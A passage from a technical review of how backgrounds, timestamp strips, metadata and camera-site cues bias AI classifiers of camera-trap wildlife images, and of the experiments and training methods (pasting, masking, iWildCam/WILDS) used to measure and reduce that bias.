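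Wrong labels do more damage. Suppose 40 other sites have no muntjacs, each has 100 images of other animals, and the classifier labels one in 100 of those images as a muntjac. About 25 of the 40 sites will have at least one false record. If logging makes such mistakes more common, muntjacs will seem to spread.

Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025, *Essential tools but overlooked bias*) found the same imbalance in simulated surveys, where precision affected the error in occupancy over 20 times as much as recall did. Their simulation distributed mistakes at random, though, so it did not test what happens when recall falls in one habitat but not in another.

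They also compared two classifiers with expert labels on 51,588 images from 35 cameras in Doñana National Park in Spain. The estimated occupancy of rabbits and hares was 0.24 with the experts' labels, 0.55 with labels from a classifier trained largely on local whole images, and 0.76 with labels from DeepFaune, which works on crops. For wild boar, both classifiers led to estimates that were too high where the animals were scarce and too low where they were common. Such errors understate real differences between habitats, and neither local training images nor cropping prevented them.

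*Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), by Thornton and colleagues in The Applied Ecologist, is more reassuring. It describes a comparison of AI and expert labels at three study sites with very diverse mammals. For most species, the AI labels led to similar models of where the animals lived and recovered many of the same relationships with gradients such as elevation. Imperfect labels can therefore still give the right ecological answer, provided the errors don't follow the gradient too closely. The SAFE images already have human labels and habitat grades, so researchers could make the same comparison for logging, species by species.

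## Experiments that remove or replace the background

The background, light, angle and mix of species can all change at a new camera, so a drop in accuracy there does not alone show that the background caused it. Cropping, as in the Borneo study, removes scenery but also enlarges the animal, and a saliency map can highlight a palm that did not affect the classifier's answer. A stronger test of cause is to change the background and keep the animal exactly as it was. If the answer changes, the background caused it, unless the editing itself did.

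In the formula for an ideal reasoner, swapping the background changes only the evidence from the background, while the prior odds and the evidence from the animal stay the same. In the invented case of porcupines and reedbuck, open ground favours reedbuck 9 to 1 and palms favour porcupine 9 to 1, so moving any animal from open ground to palms multiplies the odds of "porcupine" by 81. For a blurred animal whose shape favours reedbuck 3 to 1, the move changes the odds from 27 to 1 for reedbuck to 3 to 1 for porcupine. A classifier that ignored the background would give the same odds on both backgrounds.

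### Background alone, animal alone, or a new background

In a background-alone test, researchers remove the animal from each image and measure how well a model can still predict the label. A high score means that the background contains a usable cue, but it doesn't show that an ordinary classifier uses that cue, because an ordinary classifier can also use the animal.

One test blanks out everything in the image except the animal. If accuracy falls, the classifier may have been relying on the background, or the blank area itself may have caused errors, since the training images had no such areas. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of general object recognition, therefore uses three kinds of fill: black, white and 1/f noise, a random texture in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones. If all three give similar results, the choice of fill probably doesn't matter much.

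Pasting the animal onto a different background comes closest to what happens at a new camera, but it leaves cut edges and mismatched light. *Noise or Signal* (2020) controls for these flaws by comparing accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds with accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class. Both sets were edited the same way, so the difference in accuracy measures reliance on the background.

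Suppose a classifier recognises 85% of reedbuck in the original pictures, 80% when they are pasted onto other open scenes, and 60% when they are pasted onto palm scenes. The editing lowers the recognition rate by 5 percentage points, and the palm background lowers it by another 20. Without the open-scene control, we would attribute the whole 25-point drop to the palms.

Altering only the test pictures shows what a finished classifier relies on, while altering the training pictures shows whether a classifier can do better or worse without the cue. Most of the camera-trap experiments have altered the training pictures.

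### Predicting what a chimpanzee does from an empty scene

The most thorough test of background alone concerns behaviour rather than species. For *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset*, Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues (2025) collected 5,070 pairs of 15-second videos from 389 camera locations in 14 national parks in six African countries. Both videos in a pair come from the same camera, but only one shows a chimpanzee. In most pairs, the videos were recorded within an hour of each other, so light and vegetation should be similar. Earlier studies usually made empty scenes by painting out the actor.

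Volunteers on the website Chimp&See labelled the behaviours, which the team grouped into 14 classes, such as travel and climbing. A video can have several labels. The team trained three networks: a 2D ResNet-50, which processes single frames; a 3D ResNet-50, which also processes motion; and MViT-V2, a newer transformer for video.

The researchers trained each network once on the videos with apes and once on the empty videos, each given the labels of the ape video it was paired with. They then tested both versions on videos with apes, which was harder for the version trained on empty videos because its training data contained no apes. A baseline that used no images predicted each behaviour from how common it was. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), calculated here by ranking whole videos for each behaviour.

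| Network | Training videos | mAP, shared cameras | mAP, separate cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing baseline | None | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| 2D ResNet-50 | With apes | 41.3 | 18.1 |
| 2D ResNet-50 | Empty | 30.0 | 18.3 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | With apes | 49.3 | 30.9 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | Empty | 31.7 | 21.4 |
| MViT-V2 | With apes | 51.5 | 35.3 |
| MViT-V2 | Empty | 32.7 | 24.0 |

Brookes and colleagues summarise this as empty scenes giving about 65% of normal performance. That figure is slightly high because it includes points that guessing alone would earn. If one subtracts that baseline, the empty scenes gave the two stronger networks about 49% of their normal lead over guessing at shared cameras, and 41% to 45% at separate cameras. That is still a lot for networks trained without any apes. The 2D network barely beat guessing at separate cameras, so its ratio there means little.

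Part of what these models learned was specific to each camera. Using empty scenes, the 3D network beat guessing by 17.0 points and MViT-V2 by 18.0, but these margins fell to 6.5 and 9.1 points when the cameras were new. The rest of what they learned carried over to new places, which makes sense because a chimpanzee needs a tree to climb and a trail suggests travel. In a talk about the study, Brookes and colleagues show a video from a mountain trail that a model scored at 98% for travel and 83% for climbing. From the background alone, the scores were 81% and 63%.

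So the background is partly a proxy and partly sound evidence. The balance is probably different for species, because climbing requires something to climb, whereas a porcupine can be present without a palm. The figure of about half therefore shouldn't be applied to species classifiers.

The empty-scene scores also don't show how much the ordinary networks used the background. Another experiment suggests that they hadn't extracted everything useful from it. The team combined the features from the two trained versions of the 3D network and trained a small network on top, which raised mAP at separate cameras from 30.9 to 39.2. Perhaps the scenery added information about behaviour, or an empty view of the same place made it easier to distinguish the apes from their surroundings. Either way, giving the model more background helped it at new cameras, which is the opposite of what one would expect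 if background only misled it.

#### Labels on frames without an animal

The team also added empty frames to the ape videos during training without changing the videos' labels. As the share of empty frames grew, performance fell towards that of the models trained on empty scenes. With up to 32 times as many empty frames as original ones, the 3D network lost 14.3 points of mAP at shared cameras and MViT-V2 lost 9.1.

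Species classifiers can have the same problem. Many projects give one label to a whole burst, including any frames without the animal. A training picture labelled "porcupine" may then show only palms, so a network can learn nothing from it except the scene.

#### What subtracting the background gained

Brookes and colleagues then tried to correct for the background inside the network. The network turns each video into a list of numbers, its features. During training, they subtracted the features of the empty video from those of the ape video:

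corrected features = ape-video features − (1 − α) × empty-video features

The coefficient α rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the subtraction goes from full to none. The finished model therefore doesn't need an empty video for each new clip.

Steadily increasing α raised mAP at separate cameras from 30.9 to 36.3 for the 3D network and from 35.3 to 39.0 for MViT-V2. These gains are useful, but mAP at shared cameras also rose, by 3.5 and 2.3 points, so most of the improvement was general. The gap between shared and separate cameras shrank by only about a tenth, from 18.4 to 16.5 points for the 3D network and from 16.3 to 14.8 for MViT-V2.

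The method didn't help the 2D network. Subtracting the empty video pixel by pixel raised that network's mAP at separate cameras from 18.1 to 25.8, but made the other two networks worse. The correction also requires more computation and paired empty videos for training.

### Apes on black

Braszczok, Brookes and colleagues (2026), in *The PanAf-SBR Dataset*, blacked out every pixel outside the apes in 600 related videos, then trained and tested a network on the result. No camera location appeared in both the training and test sets. The network's mAP was 28.1, against 49.7 for a network of the same design trained and tested on the original videos.

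The loss was larger for movement and posture (55.4 to 31.1) than for social behaviour (44.0 to 28.6). But average precision rose for two kinds of contact between apes, by 17.9 points for being carried and 9.6 points for touching, perhaps because nothing else in the picture distracted from the two bodies.

All the test cameras were new to the network, so the background can't have helped only by identifying particular training sites. This agrees with the evidence from empty scenes that some background information about behaviour still applies at other sites. However, average precision for interacting with the camera fell from 44.1 to 0.1, and losing the background seems unlikely to explain a near-total failure on a behaviour directed at the camera itself. Repeating the test with a different fill would show whether the black area caused some of the drop in performance.

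### Pasting animals onto other scenes

For species classifiers, researchers have mostly tried the new-background design, as a way to improve training. Schneider and colleagues suggested that a model trained on cut-out animals pasted over varied scenes might learn to ignore backgrounds. Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues later tested this idea on Snapshot Serengeti in *Copy-paste augmentation improves automatic species identification in camera trap images*. They present it as the first such attempt, although Beery and colleagues had pasted deer onto empty frames in 2019.

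The team chose pictures with one animal, cropped each to slightly more than the animal's bounding box, and used U2-Net, a program that separates an object from its background, to cut out the animal. They discarded cut-outs that were mostly transparent, then checked the remaining 5,235 by hand and kept 3,585. They resized each cut-out by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, sometimes mirrored it, and pasted it at a random position in an empty frame, with the animal's feet in the lower half.

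They then trained YOLOv5, a detector that also names the species, on 500 real pictures per class, with and without 500 pasted ones. They repeated this for ten random splits of the sites, each with 80% for training and 20% for testing. On average, the pasted pictures raised mAP by 0.0156, with a standard error of 0.005. The team reports this as a gain of 8 ± 2%, which is relative and implies a starting score of only about 0.2. mAP is a strict measure because it averages over several requirements for how closely a predicted box must match the one a human drew. The gain is about three standard errors from zero, which is fairly convincing, though the ten splits reuse the same sites and so aren't independent.

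#### Scenes from the test sites

The empty frames came from the test sites, so the model trained on the same backgrounds it would face in the test, with many kinds of animals pasted onto them. It could learn that a particular tree at a test site is not an animal, and that the background there does not predict the species. An ecologist could do the same in practice, since a new camera soon produces plenty of empty frames. But the result is evidence that a model can adapt to backgrounds it has trained on, and only weak evidence that it learns to ignore backgrounds in general.

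Two more choices limit what we can conclude from the gain. The researchers monitored training with ten labelled pictures per class from the test sites, which a new project wouldn't have. They did this for both models, so it may have inflated both scores more than the difference between them. The pasted set also had twice as many pictures and showed the animals in new positions. Pasting the same cut-outs onto empty frames from the training sites would have shown how much of the gain depended on the test scenes.

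In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) used backgrounds only from the 243 training cameras in their version of the iWildCam data. In one variant, they pasted animals onto backgrounds from any of these cameras, and in another, they used only cameras that had recorded the animal's species.

| Backgrounds for pasted animals | Macro-F1, seen cameras | Macro-F1, unseen cameras |
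|---|---|---|
| No pasting | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| Any training camera | 47.1 | 34.7 |
| Cameras that had recorded the species | 50.2 | 36.5 |

Pasting animals onto any background raised macro-F1 by 4.5 points at unseen cameras. The gain at seen cameras was 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. If extra pictures or new animal positions had caused the improvement, scores should have risen at both. Breaking the link between species and background would be expected to help mainly at unseen cameras, so this is stronger evidence than the Serengeti result that the link was hurting performance.

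Restricting which cameras supplied the pasted backgrounds raised the score at unseen cameras by another 1.8 points. Gao and colleagues attribute this gain to habitat, which is sound evidence about species, unlike the number of trees in view. For example, wild elephants don't live in Guatemala, so a classifier that learns to expect them equally in a Guatemalan forest and a Kenyan savanna has lost useful information. Restricted pasting varies the details of the scene while roughly preserving the habitat.

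#### The species that lost

In the Serengeti experiment, pasting made performance substantially worse for eight classes (17% of the total): bat-eared fox, civet, eland, elephant, hippopotamus, striped hyena, rodents and waterbuck. All but the elephant are active at night or at dusk to some degree. Mesnage and colleagues had not matched the time of day, so a grey animal from a night picture could be pasted into a sunlit scene. They point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because performance improved for aardvarks and porcupines, which are also nocturnal.

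Some pasted pictures were also unrealistic, such as one of an elephant smaller than the blades of grass in front of the camera. A detector trained on these would learn misleading size cues for elephants. This might matter more for elephants than for animals whose size in the frame varies less, but the team did not test it.

Pasting helped when there were only one or two real pictures per class but hurt when there were four or eight, which the researchers found hard to explain.

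#### Balancing cameras, species and time of day

*Improving the domain adaptation of camera trap image classifiers*, a University of Guelph study, uses pasted cut-outs to test which imbalance in the training data does the most harm. In a factorial design, the researchers varied three factors in combination: the balance between species, between day and night, and between camera locations. This can show whether balancing the camera locations helps regardless of the other two factors.

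The classifier did best at new real-world locations when the synthetic pictures covered many locations equally but left the species unbalanced. One busy camera can supply most pictures of a species, as happened with reedbuck at Gorongosa, and using equal numbers from each camera makes this less likely. The result therefore suggests that the link between camera and species is a cause of poor transfer. Leaving the species unbalanced may have helped separately by making the training mix closer to the test mix, since a few common species also dominate real surveys.

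### Adapting to each camera's own scenes

Another approach adapts the classifier to each new site's background. *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models* (Rastikerdar and Guan, 2024) describes WildFiT, a system that retrains a small classifier on the camera itself. WildFiT pastes stored cut-outs of animals from the original training sites onto the new camera's own empty frames, so nobody has to label animals at the new site.

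In one test, the team trained a classifier on pictures from 154 Serengeti cameras and tried it on pictures from 27 others. Average accuracy was 70.0% without retraining and 90.5% after retraining with 250 empty frames from each new camera. The gain is far larger than Mesnage and colleagues found, but the scores aren't comparable, because WildFiT classifies whole pictures and one of its 19 classes is "empty".

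That class may account for much of the gain. At one camera, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 98.5%, which could easily happen if nearly all of that camera's pictures were empty and the original classifier had mistaken something in the scene for an animal. MixUp, a crude method that blends two pictures, reached 98.4% at the same camera and 82.8% on average. Training on pictures of the new site, even badly made ones, therefore seems to have produced more than half of the improvement. Separate scores for empty frames and for animals would show how much better the system became at identifying species.

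Pasting the animals more carefully raised accuracy further. In a version that updated only part of the network, accuracy was 82.9% with animals at random positions and 84.0% with animals at their original positions in the frame. Pasting several zebras together as a herd raised it to 85.7%, and matching the time of day raised it to 86.9%. The last gain supports the suspicion that pasting animals photographed at night into daylight scenes lowers accuracy, though the 1.2-point effect is modest.

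The scenes also have to be recent. Average accuracy over the whole period was 74.7% when the system retrained only once, on the first 80 empty frames, and 88.9% when it kept adding new frames and retraining as conditions changed. Retraining on a similar number of real, correctly labelled animal pictures from the new site gave just 71.3%, because only a few species pass a camera in any short period, while the stored cut-outs cover every species.

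### Other ways to weaken the scene as a cue

Researchers can also remove the fixed background from every image, in training and in use, rather than vary it by pasting. Mononen, Hardwick and colleagues did this in 2025 by comparing the images in a sequence and keeping what moved. Their classifier, which used these movement-masked images instead of the originals, identified sequences with animals and filtered out most of those that were empty or showed people. It also performed well on backgrounds and species absent from its training data.

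The method doesn't identify species, so the main problem of background cues remains for the model that does. It also relies on movement, so it can mistake windblown branches for animals and miss animals at rest. But if it removes a stationary object, such as a rock, before the image reaches the classifier, the classifier can't use that object as a cue.

In *Automated location invariant animal detection in camera trap images*, Shepley, Falzon and colleagues (2021) trained separate detectors for striped hyenas, rhinoceroses and pigs on varied photographs from Flickr and iNaturalist, then tested them on Snapshot Serengeti. These detectors reached 82% to 89% mAP, compared with 39% to 67% for detectors trained only on camera-trap pictures from elsewhere.

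The number of pictures can't explain the difference for pigs. The 606 online pictures gave 88.6%, while 559 camera-trap pictures from South Africa gave 53.9%, even though they showed warthogs, the same species as in the test. The rhinoceros sets differed more in size, with 1,665 online pictures and 333 from camera traps.

Varied scenery is a likely reason for the advantage, but not the only possible one. Online photographs also tend to be sharper and show animals from more angles and distances. To test the effect of varied backgrounds alone, an experiment would have to put the same cut-out pigs on a few scenes in one training set and on hundreds in another.

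The online pictures contained few of the blurred, dark and half-hidden animals typical of camera traps, and the detectors gave these animals lower confidence scores. Shepley and colleagues added camera-trap pictures from other places, equal to 5% to 20% of the online set. This raised mAP by only 2 to 4 points when they counted every detection with a confidence of at least 5%, but by 9 to 32 points when they required a confidence of 50%, which is closer to practical use. Most of the benefit came from the first 5% to 15% of added pictures.

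### Cut edges and other artefacts

Replacing a picture's background removes its cues but can add new ones. A pasted animal can have a sharp outline, light from the wrong side, and grain that doesn't match the scene. If only the training pictures with animals are edited, a network can learn to detect animals by their cut edges. If researchers paste only rare species, it can learn to associate those edges with rare species.

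A network that relies on artefacts from pasting should do worse on unedited pictures, which don't contain them. The gains from pasting are therefore unlikely to come from artefacts, and cleaner editing might have made the gains larger. Artefacts are more misleading when researchers edit the test pictures, because any drop in accuracy they cause looks like reliance on the background.

Filling in the area where an animal was removed can also reveal the animal. Brookes and colleagues made a second set of empty scenes by cutting the ape out of each video and filling the hole with the average colour of the frame. All three networks did slightly better when trained on these than on the real empty videos, by 0.3 to 2.1 points of mAP, possibly because the filled area keeps the ape's outline, size and path. For example, a patch moving up a tree trunk is a good sign of climbing even when no ape is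 visible. Scenes that never contained an ape avoid this problem, which is a strong reason to collect them.

More sophisticated editing doesn't necessarily help. Rastikerdar and Guan compared their simple pasting with two diffusion models, programs that generate or blend images, which took minutes to make a batch of 32. Simple pasting gave 90.5% accuracy, and the diffusion models gave 86.1% and 87.4%. One diffusion model left visible artefacts. The other altered the animal as well as the background, which makes it a poor choice for an experiment meant to keep the animal the same.

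As simple precautions, researchers can paste every species at the same rate and paste rocks or patches of grass onto empty frames, so that a pasted edge no longer predicts an animal. They can also borrow the control from *Noise or Signal* and paste each animal back onto an empty frame from its own camera.

With that control, it would be easy to test a finished species classifier directly. One would paste each animal it identifies correctly onto an empty frame from the animal's own camera, from another camera that often records the species, and from one that never does, matching the time of day throughout. This would show how often the original background had determined the classification, and for which species. Mesnage et al., Gao et al. and Rastikerdar et al. all retrained their models instead, which measures whether new backgrounds help.

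## Timestamps, season and place as cues

Pasting an animal onto a new scene replaces nearly everything else in the frame, including the strip of text that many camera traps print along the top or bottom edge. The strip typically gives the date, time, temperature and camera name, any of which could help a classifier guess the species. Some researchers deliberately give classifiers the time and place, because they are real evidence about which animal is likely.

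### What a printed strip could reveal

The camera name may be the strongest cue. Each of 32 cameras listed by Jeon and colleagues recorded only 7 to 17 classes, so a network that identified the camera from its name could rule out many species. The hour helps separate nocturnal animals from daytime ones, and the date and temperature indicate the season.

Much of this duplicates what the rest of the picture shows. The scene already identifies a camera seen in training, and an infrared picture was almost certainly taken in the dark. The strip could matter more when a team merges several surveys. Suppose all the pigs come from a project whose cameras print a black strip, and all the deer from one whose cameras don't. The network could then tell pigs from deer at every camera in both projects by whether the strip is there, without reading its text.

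Reading the text would be harder. Digits 40 pixels tall in a picture 2,048 pixels wide become less than 6 pixels tall when the picture is shrunk to 299 pixels wide, the input size in the Caltech study. Shrinking degrades the digits more than the colour and layout of the strip.

A camera-trap classifier could plausibly use the timestamp strip as a shortcut, but no published study seems to have measured whether one does, or to have cropped the strip to prevent it. Tøn, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) did crop the information bands from their pictures in *Metadata augmented deep neural networks for wild animal classification*, but they say they did so to reduce the load on the servers that supplied the pictures.

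The measured cases come from other fields. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found that a classifier of ordinary photographs recognised horses partly by a watermark. The pneumonia network described earlier used a metal token on the X-ray to recognise the hospital. But a mark is useful to a classifier only if it varies with the label. *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images* describes skin pictures that all contain the same black alignment marker, whatever the diagnosis, so the researchers expected a properly trained network to ignore it. They used saliency maps to check. The text strip on a camera-trap image is riskier because its text changes with place and time.

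### Testing for the strip

The simplest test is to cover the strip in the test pictures and see whether accuracy falls. Covering a band of the same size at the opposite edge would control for the effect of the blank area. But masking can miss a cue that the network uses. If the strip and the scene both identify the camera, the network can still use the scene when the strip is covered, and accuracy may hardly change.

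Swapping strips between pictures puts the strip in conflict with the animal as a cue. Researchers could start with porcupine pictures that the classifier labels correctly, paste in strips from a camera that mostly records reedbuck, and count how often the label changes to "reedbuck". As a control, they would paste strips from other porcupine pictures at the original camera into the same pictures in the same way. Changing only the hour or only the camera name would show which entry affected the label.

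Training a network on the strips alone would show how much information they contain. For cameras in the training set, the network could learn which species usually appear with each camera's name. For new cameras, it could use only the time, date, temperature and strip design. As with the background-alone tests, a high score would show only that the cue is available.

Projects can avoid the problem by cropping the strip before training. This need not lose information, because cameras usually save the date, time and camera details in the image file's EXIF data, which are text fields stored alongside the pixels. *ShadowWolf* (2025), which describes software for labelling wildlife images, warns that image processing can delete these fields, so the software stores the important ones separately. The software also uses the saved times to group pictures, starting a new group after a gap of more than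 five seconds. Teams can use the same grouping to keep each burst together when they split their data into training and test sets.

Cropping out the strip still leaves the season visible in snow, bare branches or tall grass. If all the training pictures of a species come from winter, a classifier can learn to treat snow as a sign of that species. *An approach to rapid processing of camera trap images* describes a model trained on pictures from 100 camera locations in South Carolina, taken in both winter and summer to cover seasonal changes in the background. Sampling both seasons weakens the cue only for species that appear in both. The Caltech seen-site test could not expose such a cue because its days alternated with the training days, so any link between season and species held in both sets.

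### Giving a classifier the time and place

Tøn and colleagues collected about 170,000 pictures from the Norwegian Institute for Nature Research and grouped them into 13 classes. They also described each picture with 538 numbers, which they call metadata. Temperature and position took up two numbers each. Date and time took up 67, one for each month, day of the month and hour, set to 1 if it applied and 0 otherwise.

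They considered coding time as a sine curve instead, but a sine alone gives some different times the same value. On a 24-hour cycle, 3 a.m. and 9 a.m. both have a sine of 0.71. Adding a cosine distinguishes them, because their cosines are 0.71 and −0.71. It also keeps neighbouring hours close together, unlike the on-off coding. The team suggests using both sine and cosine in later work.

The other 467 numbers, 87% of the total, came from existing networks that describe scenes. These networks scored each picture for attributes such as leaves, clouds and trees, and for the type of place it showed. Most of the "metadata" therefore described the background.

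The team combined metadata and pictures in two main ways. Late fusion adds the metadata to the list of visual features just before the final layers. Early fusion turns the metadata into multipliers between 0 and 1 and applies them to the visual features throughout the network, so a given time or place can weaken some features and leave others almost unchanged.

| Model | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
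| ResNet-50 | Pictures | 98.3% |
| Inception-v3 | Pictures | 98.4% |
| ResNet-50, late fusion | Pictures and metadata | 98.7% |
| ResNet-50, early fusion | Pictures and metadata | 98.9% |

Early fusion reduced ResNet-50's error from 1.7% to 1.1%, or about 100 fewer mistakes on a test set of some 17,000 pictures. But adding the metadata to a network that weights its features differently lowered its score from 80.5% to 79.5%.

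The test set was 10% of the pictures, and the paper doesn't mention holding out cameras or whole bursts. If the split was random, latitude and longitude work much like a camera name, even though they are accurate only to about a kilometre. The day of the month has little biological meaning, but combined with the month, hour and position it nearly identifies a single visit by an animal. If other frames from that visit were in the training set, the metadata could help the network match the test picture to them. Some of the gain may therefore disappear at new cameras, and testing on held-out sites would measure how much.

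The abstract also reports high accuracy from metadata alone, but only for small groups of easily separated classes. With all the metadata, the network was 98.9% accurate for sheep and wolves. The top scores were 87.8% for three classes and 74.6% for four. These three results are the best from about 7,500 combinations of classes and metadata. All three also use the scene attributes, which came from pictures that still contained the animal, so they don't show how well time and place work by themselves.

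### A memory of each camera

A system can also gather information about a site after it is deployed there. Context R-CNN, Beery and colleagues' detector, compares each possible animal with objects stored from up to a month of other pictures from the same camera, which don't need labels. Each stored item combines the object's visual features and position in the frame with the date and time of the picture.

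The network gives each stored item a similarity score s and converts the scores to weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If a clear warthog from last week scores 2 and a rock scores 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The network mixes the stored features in roughly those proportions and adds the result to the features of the blurred animal it is trying to identify. Warthogs often reuse a trail, so a clear view from another day can help the network identify a blurred one.

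Beery and colleagues tested this at 45 Serengeti cameras that had supplied no training images. The scores below are for long-term memory alone.

| Period covered by the memory | mAP |
|---|---|
| No memory | 37.9 |
| One minute | 50.3 |
| One hour | 52.1 |
| One day | 52.5 |
| One week | 54.1 |
| One month | 55.6 |

About 70% of the improvement came from the first minute of memory, which mostly holds other frames from the same burst. Extending the memory from a minute to a month added 5.3 points.

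With a week or a month of memory, the network gave more weight to pictures from the same time of day. It may have used the stored time, but infrared pictures also look alike, and many animals are active at regular times. The main results don't include a version of the network without the stored time, so they don't distinguish between these explanations.

The memory avoids one weakness of background cues because it comes from the camera where the detector is being used. But a confident wrong label in one picture can still influence the labels of similar objects in others, as with the tree that the detector repeatedly labeled a giraffe. An ecologist estimating occupancy could mistake ten such labels for ten independent sightings.

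### Species lists for a region

A model may be given a picture's location without that location affecting its answer. *New study maps where AI species identification fails* (Kyoseva, 2026) describes a camera-trap picture from Colombia of *Metachirus myosuros*, a small marsupial. A general-purpose AI system received the location and a description of the animal, but identified it as *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a mammal whose known range does not include Colombia.

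In the same study, Gustavo Nicolas Paez Salamanca then gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, 10,000 photographs of Colombian vertebrates from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. He told the model only that each animal came from Colombia and required it to name a species every time. It was right for 9.5% of the photographs overall, with 17–19% for mammals and reptiles and under 5% for amphibians, birds and fishes. It generally did better on species with more public photographs. The pictures weren't from camera traps, and the article doesn't report how many wrong answers were species unknown in Colombia, so the 9.5% shows little about how well the model used the location.

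A geographic filter is stricter, because it removes every species that isn't on a list for the region. Suppose a classifier gives a foreign species a probability of 0.5 and two local species 0.3 and 0.2. The filter removes the foreign species and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The first local species is now the top prediction, and its probability has doubled without any new information about the animal.

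The filter helps when the animal is one of the two local species, but otherwise it replaces an obviously suspicious answer with a believable wrong one. Keeping the unfiltered answer as well would let a reviewer see when the classifier first chose a species not known at the site, which is usually an error but occasionally a new arrival.

The list also has to be current, because a filter based on an old one can exclude the correct name. The same fieldwork in Colombia recorded *Coendou vossi*, a porcupine that zoologists recognised as a distinct species only in 2025, and the AI gave it an older name. Paez Salamanca recommends checking AI suggestions against current classifications and known ranges, and sending uncertain or important records to specialists.

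### When the cue biases the ecology

Whether a classifier should use time or place depends partly on whether the cue predicts species the same way in the new setting. A camera's name doesn't help identify species at a new site. The month may be a useful cue across Norway, but the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere. The hour may be useful over a wide area if the cameras' clocks are right, though animals can change when they are active if people or predators move in.

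The cue must also be independent of the question the labels will answer. Suppose a project takes 1,000 pictures of hares and 1,000 of rabbits each year (the numbers are invented). In the first year, 80% of the hare pictures and 20% of the rabbit pictures are taken at night. Later, both species become equally active by day and night. Each year, 40% of both the day and the night pictures are too blurred to tell the two species apart.

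The classifier labels every clear picture correctly, but it labels blurred animals "hare" at night and "rabbit" by day because it has learned the first year's pattern.

| Year | Hare pictures from the night, true share | Share according to the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| Later year | 50% | 70% | 80% |

The classifier records 1,000 hares in both years, so its labels work for comparing total numbers but are misleading for a study of activity. Even in the first year, when the cue is reliable and accuracy is high, the labels exaggerate how nocturnal hares are. Between the two years, the true nocturnal share falls by 30 percentage points, but the recorded share falls by only 18 because only the clear pictures, 60% of the total, can show the change.

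Recording probabilities instead of firm labels solves only part of this. If each blurred night animal counts as 0.8 of a hare and each blurred daytime animal as 0.2, the first year's figure becomes the correct 80%. The later figure is 62%, so the recorded fall is still 18 points. The classifier keeps applying the pattern it learned in the first year to the blurred pictures, so the study is to that extent circular.

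For the activity study, it would be better to identify animals from their appearance alone and leave the blurred ones unidentified. In this example, that gives 80% and then 50%. Real night pictures are often worse than daytime ones, so the project would also have to correct for the night animals it left out.

Habitat works the same way. Tøn and colleagues give the example of a mountain scene pushing their network towards "goat" when a picture is ambiguous. This may well improve accuracy, but a study using those labels to measure how strongly goats prefer mountains would partly measure the network's tendency to label animals in mountain scenes as goats. In *Use of trail camera images by CV?*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, one user describes many photographs of vegetation that the site's model had identified as anoles, a kind of lizard. The spots looked right for anoles, but there were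 none in the pictures. This is only one person's account, but a habitat study that included such records would find anoles in the places the model associates with them.

Geographic filters have the same limitation when researchers study where species live. If a filter allows only species already known in a region, the resulting labels can be used to count those species, but they can't show that another species has moved in.

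## Training methods meant to ignore the site (iWildCam and WILDS)

Cropping and pasting change the training pictures, while other methods change the training objective so that the network is rewarded less for using cues that work only at particular sites. Researchers needed a shared test at unseen sites to compare these methods, and the first one used images from the Caltech cameras.

### From one dataset to a yearly competition

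In 2018, the Caltech team started iWildCam, a yearly competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2019) describes the first round, which had 292,732 images from 143 sites. Entrants only had to separate images with animals from empty ones. The organisers randomly assigned 70 sites to training, 5 to validation and 68 to testing.

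Their baseline network was 74.1% accurate. The winner, Stefan Schneider, later the first author of the Alberta study, reached 93.4% by combining five networks that used very small versions of the pictures. Schneider also tried a model designed to remove associations with location, but it brought no overall improvement.

The 2019 round was much harder. The training camera-trap images came from the American Southwest, and the test used 153,730 images from 100 sites in Idaho. Five of the seven kinds of animal in the test, including moose and wolves, did not appear in the training camera-trap images, so *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* offered entrants photographs from iNaturalist and computer-generated scenes to fill the gaps. The baseline's accuracy was 27.6% and its macro-F1 was only 0.125. Region, species and cameras all changed together, so these low scores are weak evidence about the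 effect of backgrounds.

*The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* extended the test to cameras around the world and added satellite images of their surroundings. In the next round, which *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) describes, entrants had to count animals. That round covered 206 species at 414 sites in 12 countries, according to *Counting Animals in Camera-Traps Image Sequences without Count Labels* (2026), and still kept the training and test sites separate.

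### The iWildCam task in WILDS

Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues used the 2020 data for one of the ten tasks in *WILDS*. The competition's organisers were saving their test images for a later round, so the WILDS team divided up the training images instead. There were 203,029 of these, from 323 cameras, in 182 classes including "empty".

| Part of the data | Cameras | Images |
|---|---|---|
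| Training | 243 | 129,809 |
| Validation, seen sites | Same as training | 7,314 |
| Test, seen sites | Same as training | 8,154 |
| Validation, unseen sites | 32 | 14,961 |
| Test, unseen sites | 48 | 42,791 |

The test images from seen sites came from different days than the training images, and the team never split a burst between the two sets. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored a macro-F1 of 47.0 at seen sites and 31.0 at unseen sites (on a scale from 0 to 100).

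The model's accuracy fell much less than its macro-F1, from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of all images are empty, and accuracy depends mainly on those and on a few common species. The scores also depended on which cameras were used. Macro-F1 was higher at the 32 validation cameras (37.4) than at the 48 test cameras, but accuracy was lower (62.7%), partly because fewer of the images were empty.

### What each method minimises

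Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is on an image. The usual choice is the loss ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct species. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.22 if the network gave a porcupine a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. The average loss at site s, which has nₛ training images, is

Lₛ = (1/nₛ) Σᵢ ℓᵢ

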